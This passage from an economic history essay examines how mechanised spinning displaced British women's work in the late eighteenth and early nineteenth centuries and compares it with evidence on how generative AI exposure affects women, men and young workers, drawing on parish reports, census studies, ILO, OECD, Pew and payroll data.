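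How much the women lost depends partly on how many hours they spun. Allen assumes that a typical spinner worked the equivalent of about 100 full days a year. Humphries and Schneider think that many worked full time whenever they could get fibre and had no other work. They note that married women produced at most a quarter less than single women, a smaller gap than one would expect if most wives had spun only in spare moments. Either way, the 700,000 were people rather than full-time jobs, so the loss in working hours was smaller than the headcount suggests.

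The headcount of hand spinners is conservative. Craig Muldrew, the historian who first measured the industry's size, estimated that it employed over a million women and children by 1750. Schneider had earlier calculated, from fibre supplies and the new output figures, that there were between 1.18 and 1.38 million in the 1770s.

### What the parishes reported

Schneider searched his 200-odd written sources for remarks on whether women in a particular place could find work, what kind of work it was, and whether machines had taken any of it. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of the study, uses over 2,200 observations, including some from county surveys of farming.

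Arthur Young, a writer on agriculture, made three tours of England around 1770 and published books about them that included reports from correspondents. Women could find work in almost all the places his books describe, and more than half of those places had spinning. Eden covered fewer places in 1797 and found only a handful where women's work was scarce or seasonal.

Women's employment had changed greatly by the time of the 1834 inquiry into poor relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported that women had little or only irregular work, and 14 percent reported that they had none. Nineteen percent, including some of the same parishes, said the work was seasonal. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the inquiry had not asked about it.

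Young and the 1834 inquiry covered different sets of places, so the change might only mean that Young had visited busier ones. Schneider therefore compared the places that appear in both. Around 1770 women had work in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 percent had spinning. In 1834 none of them reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported that the work was seasonal.

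The seasonal answers fit women's earlier pattern of working in the fields at harvest and spinning in the winter, when farms did not need them. Without spinning, a woman might still have some weeks of paid work in August, so an official would not necessarily have called her unemployed. Much of the damage was months without earnings for women who still had some work, which no census of occupations would have recorded.

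### Whether machines were to blame

Schneider leaves non-responses out of his comparison over time. About one in ten of the roughly 15,000 parishes and townships responsible for their own poor in England and Wales replied in 1834. Those with a lot of poverty may have been readier to fill in a long questionnaire about it, which would make the results too bleak. Matching does not solve the problem, because only places that replied in 1834 could enter the comparison. The writers' interests also differed, since Young was a visitor looking for good farming, while many of those who replied in 1834 had to explain why poor relief was costing so much. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but missing replies cannot plausibly account for the fall in spinning from more than two-fifths of the matched places to none.

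Changes in farming are a more serious rival explanation. Grain prices had fallen after the Napoleonic Wars, and by the early 1830s many parishes in the south and east did not have enough farm work even for men. Women's farm work had been shrinking for other reasons too. Burnette mentions larger, enclosed farms and the spread of the scythe, which was heavier than the sickle and was not used by women. She notes that women lost the most work in the east, where farms increasingly specialised in grain. In an article for the British Academy, Humphries and Schneider themselves say that spinning disappeared just as arable farms needed less labour.

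So some of the shortage of regular work in 1834 would have existed without any spinning machine. The matched places also support this. Half of them were short of regular work in 1834, but only somewhat more than 40 percent had reported spinning around 1770. Unless Young overlooked some spinners, a few places must have been short of work for a reason other than the loss of spinning.

Eden's results make it even harder to separate the causes. By 1797 machines had taken over most cotton spinning, yet he found few places where women lacked work. Part of the reason is that wool and flax, which mattered far more than cotton to most country spinners, mechanised later. The worst losses in those trades therefore came in the same decades as the great wave of enclosures and the farm slump. With better records, a regression might separate these causes, but for now nobody can say what share of the 34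 percent was due to machines.

The causes also made each other worse. In 1770 a woman who lost her farm work could turn to hand spinning, but in 1834 she could not. The farming objection is therefore a reason to discount Schneider's percentages, but not to reject his main claim that machines had removed the largest source of work women could fall back on.

Schneider has a much stronger case against scholars who argue that women left paid work by choice, because they preferred housework or leisure once their husbands earned more. Most of the spinning work had gone before men's earnings rose substantially, and in 1834 the parishes complained of a lack of work, not of a lack of women willing to do it. The argument also applies only to married women, and Erickson (2024), a historian at Cambridge, points out that more than half of all women aged 15 or over were unmarried at any given time. She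 calls the effect of mechanised spinning on women's employment "catastrophic". Choice does seem to explain some cases higher up the social scale. Burnette thinks farmers' wives gave up running the dairy because greater prosperity let them.

Long-run figures are consistent with a fall in the share of women doing paid work, though they cannot date it precisely. *Gender and work*, by Cambridge's population history group Campop, reports that virtually all women who appeared before London courts around 1700 had paid work. The 1851 census recorded 43 percent of adult women as working, and Campop thinks earlier rates were higher. However, London was not typical of the country, and the census missed many women who worked. Campop treats the link between this fall and spinning machines as a hypothesis.

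Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Nobel laureate, is one of many economists who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale job losses and long-term unemployment. These sceptics often cite the 1960s, when people feared automation but unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. Schneider responds that hundreds of thousands of hand spinners lost their livelihoods, and that many of their villages were still short of work for women half a century later. Even if much of that shortage is attributed to the farm slump, the spinners' case is still evidence that technology has caused such losses at least once.

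The loss of hand spinning is consistent with the view that an economy eventually finds other work for people. The 1851 census counted 2.8 million women and girls with occupations, in a population more than twice as large as in 1770. Some 1.1 million of them were in domestic service, although Burnette warns that this figure includes relatives who kept house and women who actually worked on farms. Many daughters and granddaughters of spinners must have become servants, dressmakers or weavers. But a woman who lost her spinning work at thirty in 1785 would have been 96 in 1851, so the recovery in total employment came too late to help her.

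### How spinning became men's work

Women worked early spinning machines such as the jenny and the water frame, but the mule overtook both, and mule spinning became almost exclusively a man's job.

The way the mule worked may explain this. It carried its spindles on a wheeled carriage. On the early hand-powered version, the spinner drew the carriage out to stretch and twist the yarn, then pushed it back while winding the finished yarn onto the spindles. More spindles made the carriage heavier, and the spinner moved it back and forth all day.

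Tertzakian (2024), in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, examined the business records of Samuel Oldknow for 1788 to 1792, when spinners still worked the mule by hand. Oldknow was a pioneer of fine cotton manufacturing and one of the first to adopt the machine. Men earned more than women, but Tertzakian found no sign that Oldknow paid women less simply because they were women. The finest yarn earned the highest piece rates, and it was easier to make on larger mules, which took more strength to work. The shift from women to men had therefore begun before mule spinning moved into factories, so factory owners and factory rules cannot have started it.

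Oldknow was only one employer, and he specialised in fine yarn, for which a large mule was most useful. For coarser yarn, a smaller mule that a woman could manage might have been adequate. His records are good evidence of why men entered the trade, but they cannot show that strength was the deciding factor everywhere.

Other historians, such as Paul Minoletti in a 2013 article on how factory production affected women's opportunities in textiles, put more weight on ideas about which work was proper for women. Custom seems unlikely to have caused men's initial move into mule spinning, because spinning had been women's work for centuries. It better explains why women did not get the work back. From the 1790s, power took over part of the effort of moving the carriage, yet men kept the job, and in Lancashire they kept it even on the self-acting mule.

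Burnette attributes the male monopoly on mule spinning to strength and the opposition of the male spinners. In Glasgow, men violently attacked women who worked as mule spinners and the employers who hired them. The men would have had no need to do this if no woman could do the work, so at least some women evidently could. Some employers also wanted to hire women, probably because they could pay them less. Most likely, men took up mule spinning in the 1780s because it required strength, and organised exclusion, helped by custom, kept most women out once strength mattered less.

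Even so, 57 percent of the workers were female in returns from about 270 factories in 1833, nearly all of them textile mills. The share was 58 percent in cotton and 67 percent in flax. This seems to contradict Schneider's statement that men and boys held most of the new factory jobs. But he counts only the jobs that the new technologies created directly, which probably gives more weight to the mule rooms, and he uses the 1851 census, taken eighteen years later. That census counted 661,000 men and boys and 635,000 women and girls in textiles of every kind, at home and in factories.

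His conclusion would hold even if all 635,000 women and girls had worked in mills. They would have made up only about 3 percent of the population, compared with 8 percent in hand spinning alone around 1770.

The jobs women got in the mills went mostly to the young. Two-thirds of female factory workers in 1833 were under 21. Women aged 21 or over made up less than a fifth of the whole factory workforce, and at age 30 a woman in a factory earned a third of what a man did. Many of the girls joined broken threads as assistants to male mule spinners, whereas their grandmothers had spun on their own account.

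Humphries and Schneider describe a mismatch between the old work and the new in numbers, location, skills and family structure. Factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what a hand spinner had earned, so women had a reason to take the jobs. But the early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote valleys, and their owners wanted many women and children but few men. A labourer's family that moved to a mill might find work for everybody except the father. Employers struggled to recruit, and many turned to pauper apprentices, orphans who had no family to bring.

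The machine also changed what a spinner needed. At the wheel she needed trained fingers, space in the cottage and whatever hours she could fit around the farm and the children. Mule spinning took strength and, in the factory era, a full day away from home. Most of what had qualified a countrywoman for spinning no longer counted, and men, who had no experience of it, were in a better position to get the most valuable of the new jobs.

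The strongest evidence that women shared in the new work comes from weaving, where they gained jobs first at handlooms and later in the power-loom factories. But this helped mainly women who lived near the cotton districts, and power looms arrived in large numbers only in the 1820s and 1830s, too late for most of those who had lost their spinning work. Women in a few other places found substitutes. In Bedfordshire, women made lace for about six shillings a week in the late eighteenth century, and others plaited straw for hats at four to six shillings, two or three times what most spinners had earned. Both trades later declined, lace after a lacemaking machine appeared in 1809 and straw plaiting after foreign competition returned in the 1820s.

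### The spinners' households

The lost spinning wages had been small, but they mattered to poor families. In the 1750s, men doing casual work earned about eleven pence a day on average and spinners just under four, so a wife who spun full time earned about a quarter of a labouring couple's total. Daughters who spun added to the family's earnings.

Schneider (2023) found that the loss of hand spinning probably affected family incomes unequally, depending on the make-up of the household and the local labour market. A family with a weaver could gain overall while the weaving boom lasted, but a farm labourer's family in a county without weaving lost the spinning income and gained nothing in return. Widows and single women were the most exposed, since they had no man's wage to rely on. Spinning had allowed some women to live independently, although it would hardly have supported children as well.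 At seven pence a pound, Widow Watson, the most regular of Griggs's spinners, would have earned a little over a shilling a week.

Many families turned to poor relief, and many people at the time blamed the loss of spinning for the rising cost of that relief. People petitioned and rioted against the machines, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them, but the government let them spread. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, suggest that the government accepted the women's unemployment partly because male weavers were doing better.

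Humphries and Schneider also argue, more broadly, that the loss of spinning helped to create the male breadwinner family, in which a husband earns the money and a wife does unpaid work at home. Economists usually explain this arrangement by rising wages, which let families choose to keep mothers at home and children at school. Humphries and Schneider argue instead that women lost their earnings first, and families came to depend on men who did not yet earn enough to support them. If the man fell ill, died or lost his job, the household had no second wage and quickly became destitute. On this view, the breadwinner ideal came later and made an arrangement that families had been forced into seem respectable.

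The order of events supports Humphries and Schneider, at least for labouring families in the south and east. They concede that men had perhaps long been the main earners in most families, in which case the machines strengthened an existing pattern. They trace the breadwinner family's influence into the British welfare state, which relied on women to care for children and the old without pay, and into the present gender pay gap. Schneider thinks the destruction of hand spinning was probably an important reason why women's paid employment did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. But marriage bars, trade union policy, family size and the rise of heavy industry also affected women's work over those two centuries, and no one has yet measured how much of this later history is due to the loss of hand spinning.

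## Women and men in jobs exposed to generative AI

Spinning machines took work from women because hand spinning was women's work. Women and men still largely do different jobs, so generative AI could also take more work from one sex than the other. But published estimates of the gap in risk range from none to fivefold.

### Why the estimates differ

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, and Poland's National Research Institute scored occupations using nearly 30,000 job descriptions, surveys of workers, expert reviews and AI models, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). They put 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide, and 2.4 percent of men's, in the group where generative AI could automate the most tasks. In high-income countries, where more people work in offices, the figures were 9.6 percent for women and 3.5 percent for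 men, as United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap* reports. The ILO estimates that about a quarter of all jobs have some exposure, and it expects most of these to change rather than disappear.

The OECD policy brief *Algorithm and Eve* finds that women and men are about equally exposed to AI across 22 countries. The OECD measures exposure by how far the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do, and it includes all AI, not only generative AI. Scientists, engineers, IT professionals and chief executives are among the most exposed, and women hold under 35 percent of the jobs in each of these groups. Keyboard clerks, customer service clerks and people who record figures are also highly exposed. Most of these workers are women, and their jobs don't usually require a degree. Average exposure is similar for women and men because men hold most of the jobs in the first set of occupations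 and women hold most of those in the second.

Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that exposure to language models is higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI more broadly is higher in male-dominated ones. The ILO and the OECD therefore disagree partly because they measure exposure to different technologies. She also found that among male-dominated occupations, exposure is mostly in the skilled, well-paid ones, whereas among female-dominated occupations it is about the same in low-skilled, low-paid ones as in skilled, well-paid ones.

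The estimates also depend on how researchers define high exposure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divides American occupations into five groups, using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. In a national survey for 2022, 41.4 percent of working women aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups, compared with 34.0 percent of men. Among workers aged 50 and over, the shares were 52.9 and 47.5 percent. The ILO reported a wider gap in March 2026, with 16 percent of female-dominated occupations in its highest exposure categories, compared with 3 percent of male-dominated ones.

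| What the estimate counts | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: average overlap between job and AI, 22 countries | Roughly equal | Roughly equal | About 1 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups of five, US | 41.4% | 34.0% | 1.2 |
| ILO 2025: jobs in the highest-risk group, worldwide | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| ILO 2025: jobs in the highest-risk group, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
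| ILO 2026: female- and male-dominated occupations in the highest categories | 16% | 3% | 5.3 |

The rows cover different countries and methods, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between women and men is small among all workers whose jobs AI might affect, but large among those whose jobs it could mostly automate.

The last row exaggerates the gap because it counts occupations rather than people. The ILO examined 436 occupations and classed 82 as female-dominated, according to 7news. Sixteen percent of 82 is about 13 occupations, and an occupation that employs a few thousand women counts as much as secretarial work, which employs millions. Futurism reported that the ILO's estimate of the high-risk share of women's jobs in high-income countries rose from 7.8 percent in 2023 to 9.6 percent in 2025. The ILO refined its method between the two estimates, so the rise may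 have little to do with AI.

*A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) finds that in most of the six economies studied, a larger share of women than men work in exposed occupations. It concludes that women are both more likely than men to benefit from AI and more vulnerable to disruption.

### Clerical work

Clerical jobs account for most of the gap between women and men at the top of the ILO's exposure scale. Most secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants are women, and much of their work is entering data, formatting documents and arranging schedules. Men without degrees are more likely to drive trucks, build houses or move freight, which language models cannot do. Clerical workers also make up most of the 6.1 million Americans Manning and Aguirre identify as vulnerable.

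Sam Manning, one of the two researchers behind that estimate, gave part of the explanation in an interview quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women*. He said that exposed jobs in fields such as marketing or finance draw on a wide range of skills, while the core skills of administrative jobs are more narrowly defined. For example, a marketing manager who no longer writes first drafts still has other work to do, which may not be true of a typist who no longer types.

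Clerical jobs have started to shrink in the United States, though unevenly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, exposed to AI. Their total employment fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Customer service representatives and some types of secretary and salesperson lost the most. Without medical secretaries, a fast-growing occupation on the list, the fall was 1.6 percent.

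Medical secretaries are at least as exposed as general secretaries, but their numbers grew because health care was expanding. The losses elsewhere might be the first effects of AI, but the annual totals do not distinguish the effects of AI from those of older office software or the movement of call centres abroad.

Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, argue that exposure scores miss some of the risk to women. Employers often see "supporting" work as easy to replace completely, and are quicker to cut part-time, fixed-term and low-paid jobs, which women disproportionately hold. The report is a theoretical framework based on other people's studies, so it does not estimate how much these factors matter. But two people with the same job title can face different risks if only one has a permanent contract.

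### What has happened to men's and women's employment

In October 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026). The study compares men's and women's employment in two periods, 2017–19 and January 2023 to June 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate.

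Pew scored 480 occupations by how much generative AI could perform or assist with their important tasks. Scores ranged from 0, for the least exposed occupation, to 3.5. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026) reports scores of 0.80 for carpenters, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.10 for software developers. Pew then compared men's and women's employment growth within each occupation and tested whether the gap widened as exposure rose.

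| Education | Men's employment, per extra point of exposure | Women's employment, per extra point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

A bank teller's job is 0.84 points more exposed to generative AI than a carpenter's. The model implies that employment in jobs like the teller's did about 8 percent worse than in jobs like the carpenter's for women with a high school diploma or less, but about 7 percent better for men with the same education.

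Pew says these figures don't establish that AI caused the changes. The men's gains apply to few people, because most men without degrees work in jobs with low exposure. Percentage changes can also mislead when one sex is a small minority. In an occupation with 90,000 women and 10,000 men, a shift of 1,000 jobs from women to men would cut women's employment by about 1 percent and raise men's by 10 percent.

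Rising education may also explain some of the women's losses. Women's overall employment hardly varied with exposure, but it fell steeply with exposure among women without degrees. The most likely explanation is that women with degrees now hold a larger share of exposed jobs. If a secretary with a high school diploma retires and a woman with a degree replaces her, Pew's figures show a loss for less educated women although nobody was displaced. Women without degrees would still have fewer openings.

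The comparison's biggest weakness is that it covers two long periods, so it cannot show when the gap opened. It spans the pandemic, which closed offices and moved many services online. Some of the reception and counter jobs that women lost may have disappeared in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Young women in the payroll records

Payroll records start closer to the arrival of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford tracks employment with data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, and its main finding is that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind other young workers. In July 2026 the researchers broke down the figures by sex for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reported the results for workers aged 22 to 25:

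| Workers aged 22–25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed group of occupations | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share in the second most exposed group | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Yearly employment growth since late 2022, least exposed group | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Yearly employment growth since late 2022, most exposed group | −4.5% | −2.5% |

Young women are more likely than young men to work in exposed jobs, but their employment has also grown more slowly in jobs that AI barely affects. Women's employment growth trailed men's by 1.4 points a year in the least exposed group and 2.0 points in the most exposed. The researchers concluded that these gaps "are not noticeably correlated with AI exposure". Growth was lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed by similar amounts for both sexes, 5.8 points a year for women and 5.2 for men.

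The published rates suggest that the mix of occupations young women work in explains less than half of their shortfall in growth, although Lichtenberg writes that it explains most of it. Women were 14.5 percentage points more likely than men to be in the two most exposed groups. Even if all the jobs in those groups shrank at the rate men saw in the most exposed group, and all other jobs grew at the rate men saw in the least exposed, the difference in mix would lower women's growth by only about 0.75 percentage points a year. The gap between women and men within the most and least exposed groups is about twice that. Unless the gap is much smaller in the three middle groups, the mix explains about a third of the shortfall, and the rest is unrelated to exposure.

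The researchers claim only that differences between the sexes in how exposure relates to employment come mainly from the occupations each sex works in. This is plausible, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. If AI is shrinking exposed jobs, women will lose more of them because more women hold them, just as the spinning jenny displaced women because they did most of the spinning.

### Whether the two results conflict

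Smith found that the gap between men and women widens with exposure, but the payroll researchers found that it hardly widens. Both findings could be right, because they come from studies of different people.

Smith's result comes from workers of all ages without degrees. Among graduates, she found no significant relationship between exposure and employment for either sex. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so the young people in the most exposed group in the payroll data probably include many graduates, and Smith's evidence gives no reason to expect their employment to diverge by sex. Many of the women behind her figures are also likely to be middle-aged secretaries and receptionists, who are not included in a breakdown for ages 22 to 25. Consistent with this, the Stanford paper found that in occupations where few workers have degrees, employment in exposed jobs fell behind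 for workers up to the age of 30. The researchers suggest that experience protects people less in such jobs.

The data also differ. The payroll sample covers full-time workers in firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and overrepresents exposed occupations, especially for women. In it, 65.8 percent of women aged 22 to 25 are in the two most exposed groups, compared with 41.4 percent in the national survey. The two sources agree fairly well on young workers in finance, information and professional services. But in education, health and public administration, exposed young workers did much better than others in the national data and slightly worse in the payroll data. Changes to the survey's weighting may account for some of this gap. Because women hold most jobs in health and education, the payroll figures may overstate how badly young women in exposed jobs are doing.

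Smith's survey represents the whole country but is much smaller. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results for narrow groups of workers were very noisy. Men with a high school diploma in highly exposed jobs are such a group, so the 8.8 percent figure is probably less reliable than it looks.

The payroll breakdown also compares broad groups of occupations, while Smith compared men and women in the same occupation. In the most exposed group, men are more likely to be software developers or to manage computer systems, and women are more likely to work in accounting or human resources. Some of the difference in growth between men and women at each level of exposure may be due to their different occupations.

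Monthly employment records from 2017 onwards, with each worker's sex, age, education and detailed occupation, could resolve most of these questions. Researchers could rerun Smith's comparison for people aged 22 to 25 and check whether the gap disappears, as the payroll breakdown suggests it should. They could also see when women without degrees began to lose ground. If the decline began in 2020 or 2021, generative AI did not start it. AI would be the best explanation if the decline began after 2022 and was largest in jobs where people hand whole tasks over to AI. The payroll researchers currently know only the usual level of education in each occupation, and the household survey is too small to divide this finely.

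### Who gets the new AI jobs

Women made up 26 percent of US hires into jobs requiring AI skills in 2025 and 50 percent of hires into other jobs, according to LinkedIn research reported in CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* and Adkins' (2026) *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*. The typical advertisement for an AI job offered about $177,000 a year, compared with roughly $80,000 for other jobs. Across 27 countries, women held 13 percent of top AI leadership posts at AI companies.

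LinkedIn is not a neutral source, since it sells recruitment services and decided which jobs to count as AI jobs. Its members are also mostly office workers and professionals. Some of the growth may come from employers adding AI to the descriptions of existing software jobs. But the ILO's separate estimate is similar, with women making up about 30 percent of the global AI workforce in 2022, only 4 percentage points more than in 2016.

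These jobs are also too few to make up for large losses elsewhere. The OECD estimates that people with the skills to build and maintain AI systems make up just over 0.3 percent of employment in its member countries. Even if women got half of these jobs, a receptionist who lost her job would be unlikely to get one. The people in these jobs are well paid but few, as engineers and mechanics were in the early power-loom mills.

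A much larger group will use AI in jobs they already have, and women started out behind men there too. In an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing workers in early 2022, 41 percent of men and 29 percent of women used AI at work. A Danish study described in the same brief found that women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was 17 points among people in the same workplace doing similar tasks. The most likely reason was that more women said they needed training first. The gap has since narrowed. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that by October 2026 similar shares of American men and women used chatbots, although men used them more often.

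Women may get less credit than men for using AI. Seo and Chung describe a British experiment in which evaluators saw identical AI-assisted CVs and were twice as likely to question the woman's competence as the man's. If managers react the same way, women who use AI as much as men would still not be promoted as often.

### Clerks and spinners

Like the hand spinners, most of today's clerical workers are women, and a new technology can do a large part of their work. But they are a much smaller share of the population. Manning and Aguirre's most vulnerable group is under 2 percent of Americans, while about 8 percent of Britons had spun for pay.

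Women today also have more alternatives than women had in the parishes of 1834. In the United States in 2026, women outnumber men in the workforce and have taken most of the recent job gains, according to *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?* (Mathis, 2026). They are also moving into jobs that men used to dominate. *Record-High Women's Employment Meets the AI Stress Test*, the job site ZipRecruiter's own research, puts women's employment in transport, warehousing and utilities 31 percent above its 2019 level. The OECD found that women's employment grew faster than men's in highly exposed occupations between 2012 and 2022, partly because more women became executives, scientists and engineers.

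Stefania Albanesi, an economist at Miami Herbert Business School, told Euronews (2025) that education helped women through the wave of new technology in the 1990s, which affected men more, and that she expects it to soften the effects of AI too. This is a good reason for optimism about women as a whole, but a weak one for clerical workers, many of whom do not have degrees. Whatever the cause, Smith's figures show women without degrees losing ground in exposed jobs while graduates hold steady. Many of the less exposed jobs open to a former secretary, such as home care and cleaning, pay less than office work. A national surplus of nursing jobs would not help her much unless she could afford to train.

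It is less clear whether men will take over the work that remains, as they did with mule spinning. Smith found that men without degrees gained in exposed occupations while similar women lost. This is the closest modern parallel, but the finding rests on a small group of men and on a comparison that begins before the pandemic. The cause would also have to be different, since using a chatbot takes no strength and nobody has yet shown that men are excluding women from exposed office jobs. Men hold most of the new jobs in the occupations that build AI, but they already held most of the technical jobs.

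## Age: young workers not hired, older workers displaced

The payroll breakdown by sex covered workers aged 22 to 25 because jobs exposed to AI have fallen furthest behind in that age group. Older workers in the same occupations have kept pace with their peers. In earlier waves of mechanisation, the workers who lost most were sometimes young and sometimes old, depending largely on how fast the occupation shrank.

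### Dismissing workers or not replacing them

An occupation shrinks when more people leave it than join it. An employer who needs fewer workers can dismiss people already in the occupation (incumbents) or stop hiring people new to it (entrants) to replace those who leave anyway.

A slow decline in an occupation falls mainly on new entrants, while a fast one also displaces existing workers. If 1,000 clerks have forty-year careers and their ages are spread evenly, about 25 retire each year. If the work shrinks by 2 percent in a year, employers need 20 fewer clerks, so they can hire five people instead of 25 and dismiss nobody. If it shrinks by 10 percent, they need 100 fewer and must dismiss 75 even if they hire no one. People also quit to change jobs, so an occupation can shrink somewhat faster than 2.5 percent a year without dismissals.

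A clerk who loses her job at fifty may have skills that other employers don't want, and she has perhaps fifteen years left to benefit from retraining. A school-leaver who can't find clerical work has invested little in the trade and has a whole career ahead. Her loss may be small if there are other decent jobs, but large otherwise.

The school-leaver's loss is also much harder to see. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so they record a dismissed clerk as an unemployed clerk but don't link someone whom no office ever hired to clerical work.

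### Children in the mills and weavers at the loom

When spinning was mechanised, women of every age lost work, and much of the new work went to the young. In the 1833 factory returns that Burnette uses, girls and women under 21 made up about 38 percent of all workers, twice the share of women 21 and over. Mill owners supplied these figures while Parliament was considering limits on child labour, and the commissioners do not seem to have checked them. Some owners had reason to hide child workers and others to exaggerate how much they needed them, so the direction of any error is unclear.

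Many workers started young. Matthew Crabtree, a 22-year-old blanket manufacturer, told a parliamentary committee in 1832 that he had entered a factory at eight and stayed four years (reprinted in Lumen Learning's *The Life of the Industrial Worker in Nineteenth-Century England*). The committee's chairman, Michael Sadler, often asked leading questions, but these are unlikely to have changed the starting ages witnesses gave. *Child labour and industrialization* (2025), which draws on factory records and the 1851 census, concludes that the census understated children's factory employment by a third. It also finds that neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts, which limited children's hours, reduced that employment quickly.

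Children's wages were low, and a cottage spinner's experience was of little use at the machine, so mill owners had no strong reason to pay more for an adult. The machines of this period therefore created demand for young workers, but the jobs were not a good start in life. Few mill workers were women over 21, which suggests that most girls left within a few years, and men held the best-paid spinning jobs.

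Handloom weaving differed because the boom after mechanised spinning drew in thousands of new weavers shortly before the power loom arrived. A boy who took up the loom at 15 in 1815, when the trade was still growing, was 35 in 1835 and 45 in 1845.

By Allen's estimates, the number of cotton handloom weavers fell by about 1.6 percent a year from 1820 to 1835, which retirement and death could have produced on their own. Over the next ten years it fell by about 11 percent a year, from 188,000 to 60,000. Even if nobody had taken up the trade in that decade and a third of the weavers had died or retired, 125,000 would have remained. So at least about 65,000 people left the trade during their working lives.

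The usual account is that younger weavers left first, while older men stayed on in a failing trade. This is plausible, because power-loom factories mostly wanted women and adolescents, and a weaver of 45 had few other skills to sell. But historians cannot follow weavers' ages through the 1820s and 1830s, because there are no usable censuses before 1841. The men who stayed still had work, but merchants could pay them less for the cloth, so headcounts miss much of what they lost.

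### Bootmakers: a trade that young men stopped entering

English bootmaking mechanised late enough for historians to follow individual workers from one census to the next, though it is not a textile trade. In *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2024) used machine learning to interpret the original job descriptions of 180 million people in the censuses of 1851 to 1911, and sorted their occupations by the tasks involved.

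Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, reports in its account of her research that about 220,000 people made boots in England in 1851. Most cut, stitched and finished the leather by hand. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather, and a worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers struck for over a year to keep the machines out.

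Vipond found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared while 144,000 new ones appeared for machinists, riveters, operators, and factory clerks and foremen. By 1911 the industry employed about 213,000 people, almost as many as sixty years earlier. The new jobs needed different skills, and most were in two counties.

When she linked individuals across censuses, she found that workers already in the trade, especially men, were rarely displaced. The craft trade shrank because young men stopped taking it up. Mechanisation was slow enough that some customers still wanted handmade boots, and the existing bootmakers could supply them until retirement.

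The finding is probably less secure for women. *A Shoemaker's Tale* (Vipond 2020), a preliminary account, estimated that about 30,000 female bootmakers suffered technological unemployment. Nearly every county lost 90 percent of its binders, who sewed the uppers by hand, soon after the sewing machine arrived. Vipond's later work revised the general picture of displacement, but binding was the task that a machine replaced most directly, so probably not all the binders stayed in work until they retired.

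The census was also taken once every ten years and did not record earnings. A bootmaker who lost his work in 1873 and was making boots again by 1875 would look secure, and so would one whose income had halved. "Rarely displaced" therefore means that most men were still making boots at the next census. Many handloom weavers also stayed in their trade while their pay collapsed.

It is debatable whether the young men lost anything. Vipond writes in her thesis that they "increasingly chose not to enter the trade", but in the abstract of a later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, she writes that "opportunities vanish for new entrants". A young man who turned down a dying craft for a better job in a boot factory had not lost much, but one who lived far from the factories and found only farm work may have lost a great deal. The census does not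 record which trade a person would have preferred.

### Telephone operators: a job that disappeared city by city

Mechanisation was much faster in American telephone exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the period from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into a board. The new switches let callers connect their own calls by dialling.

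Telephone operators were almost all young, white, American-born women, and the job was one of the most common for women in the country. A city usually switched to dial all at once, but similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare places that had lost their operators with similar places that had not.

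After the switch, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were only about 2 percent of young women's employment in a city, but turnover was high, so each job had been a first job for several women. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off this way into work for as much as 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts.

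The study tracked existing telephone operators, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose surnames had changed on marriage. It compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial telephones were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

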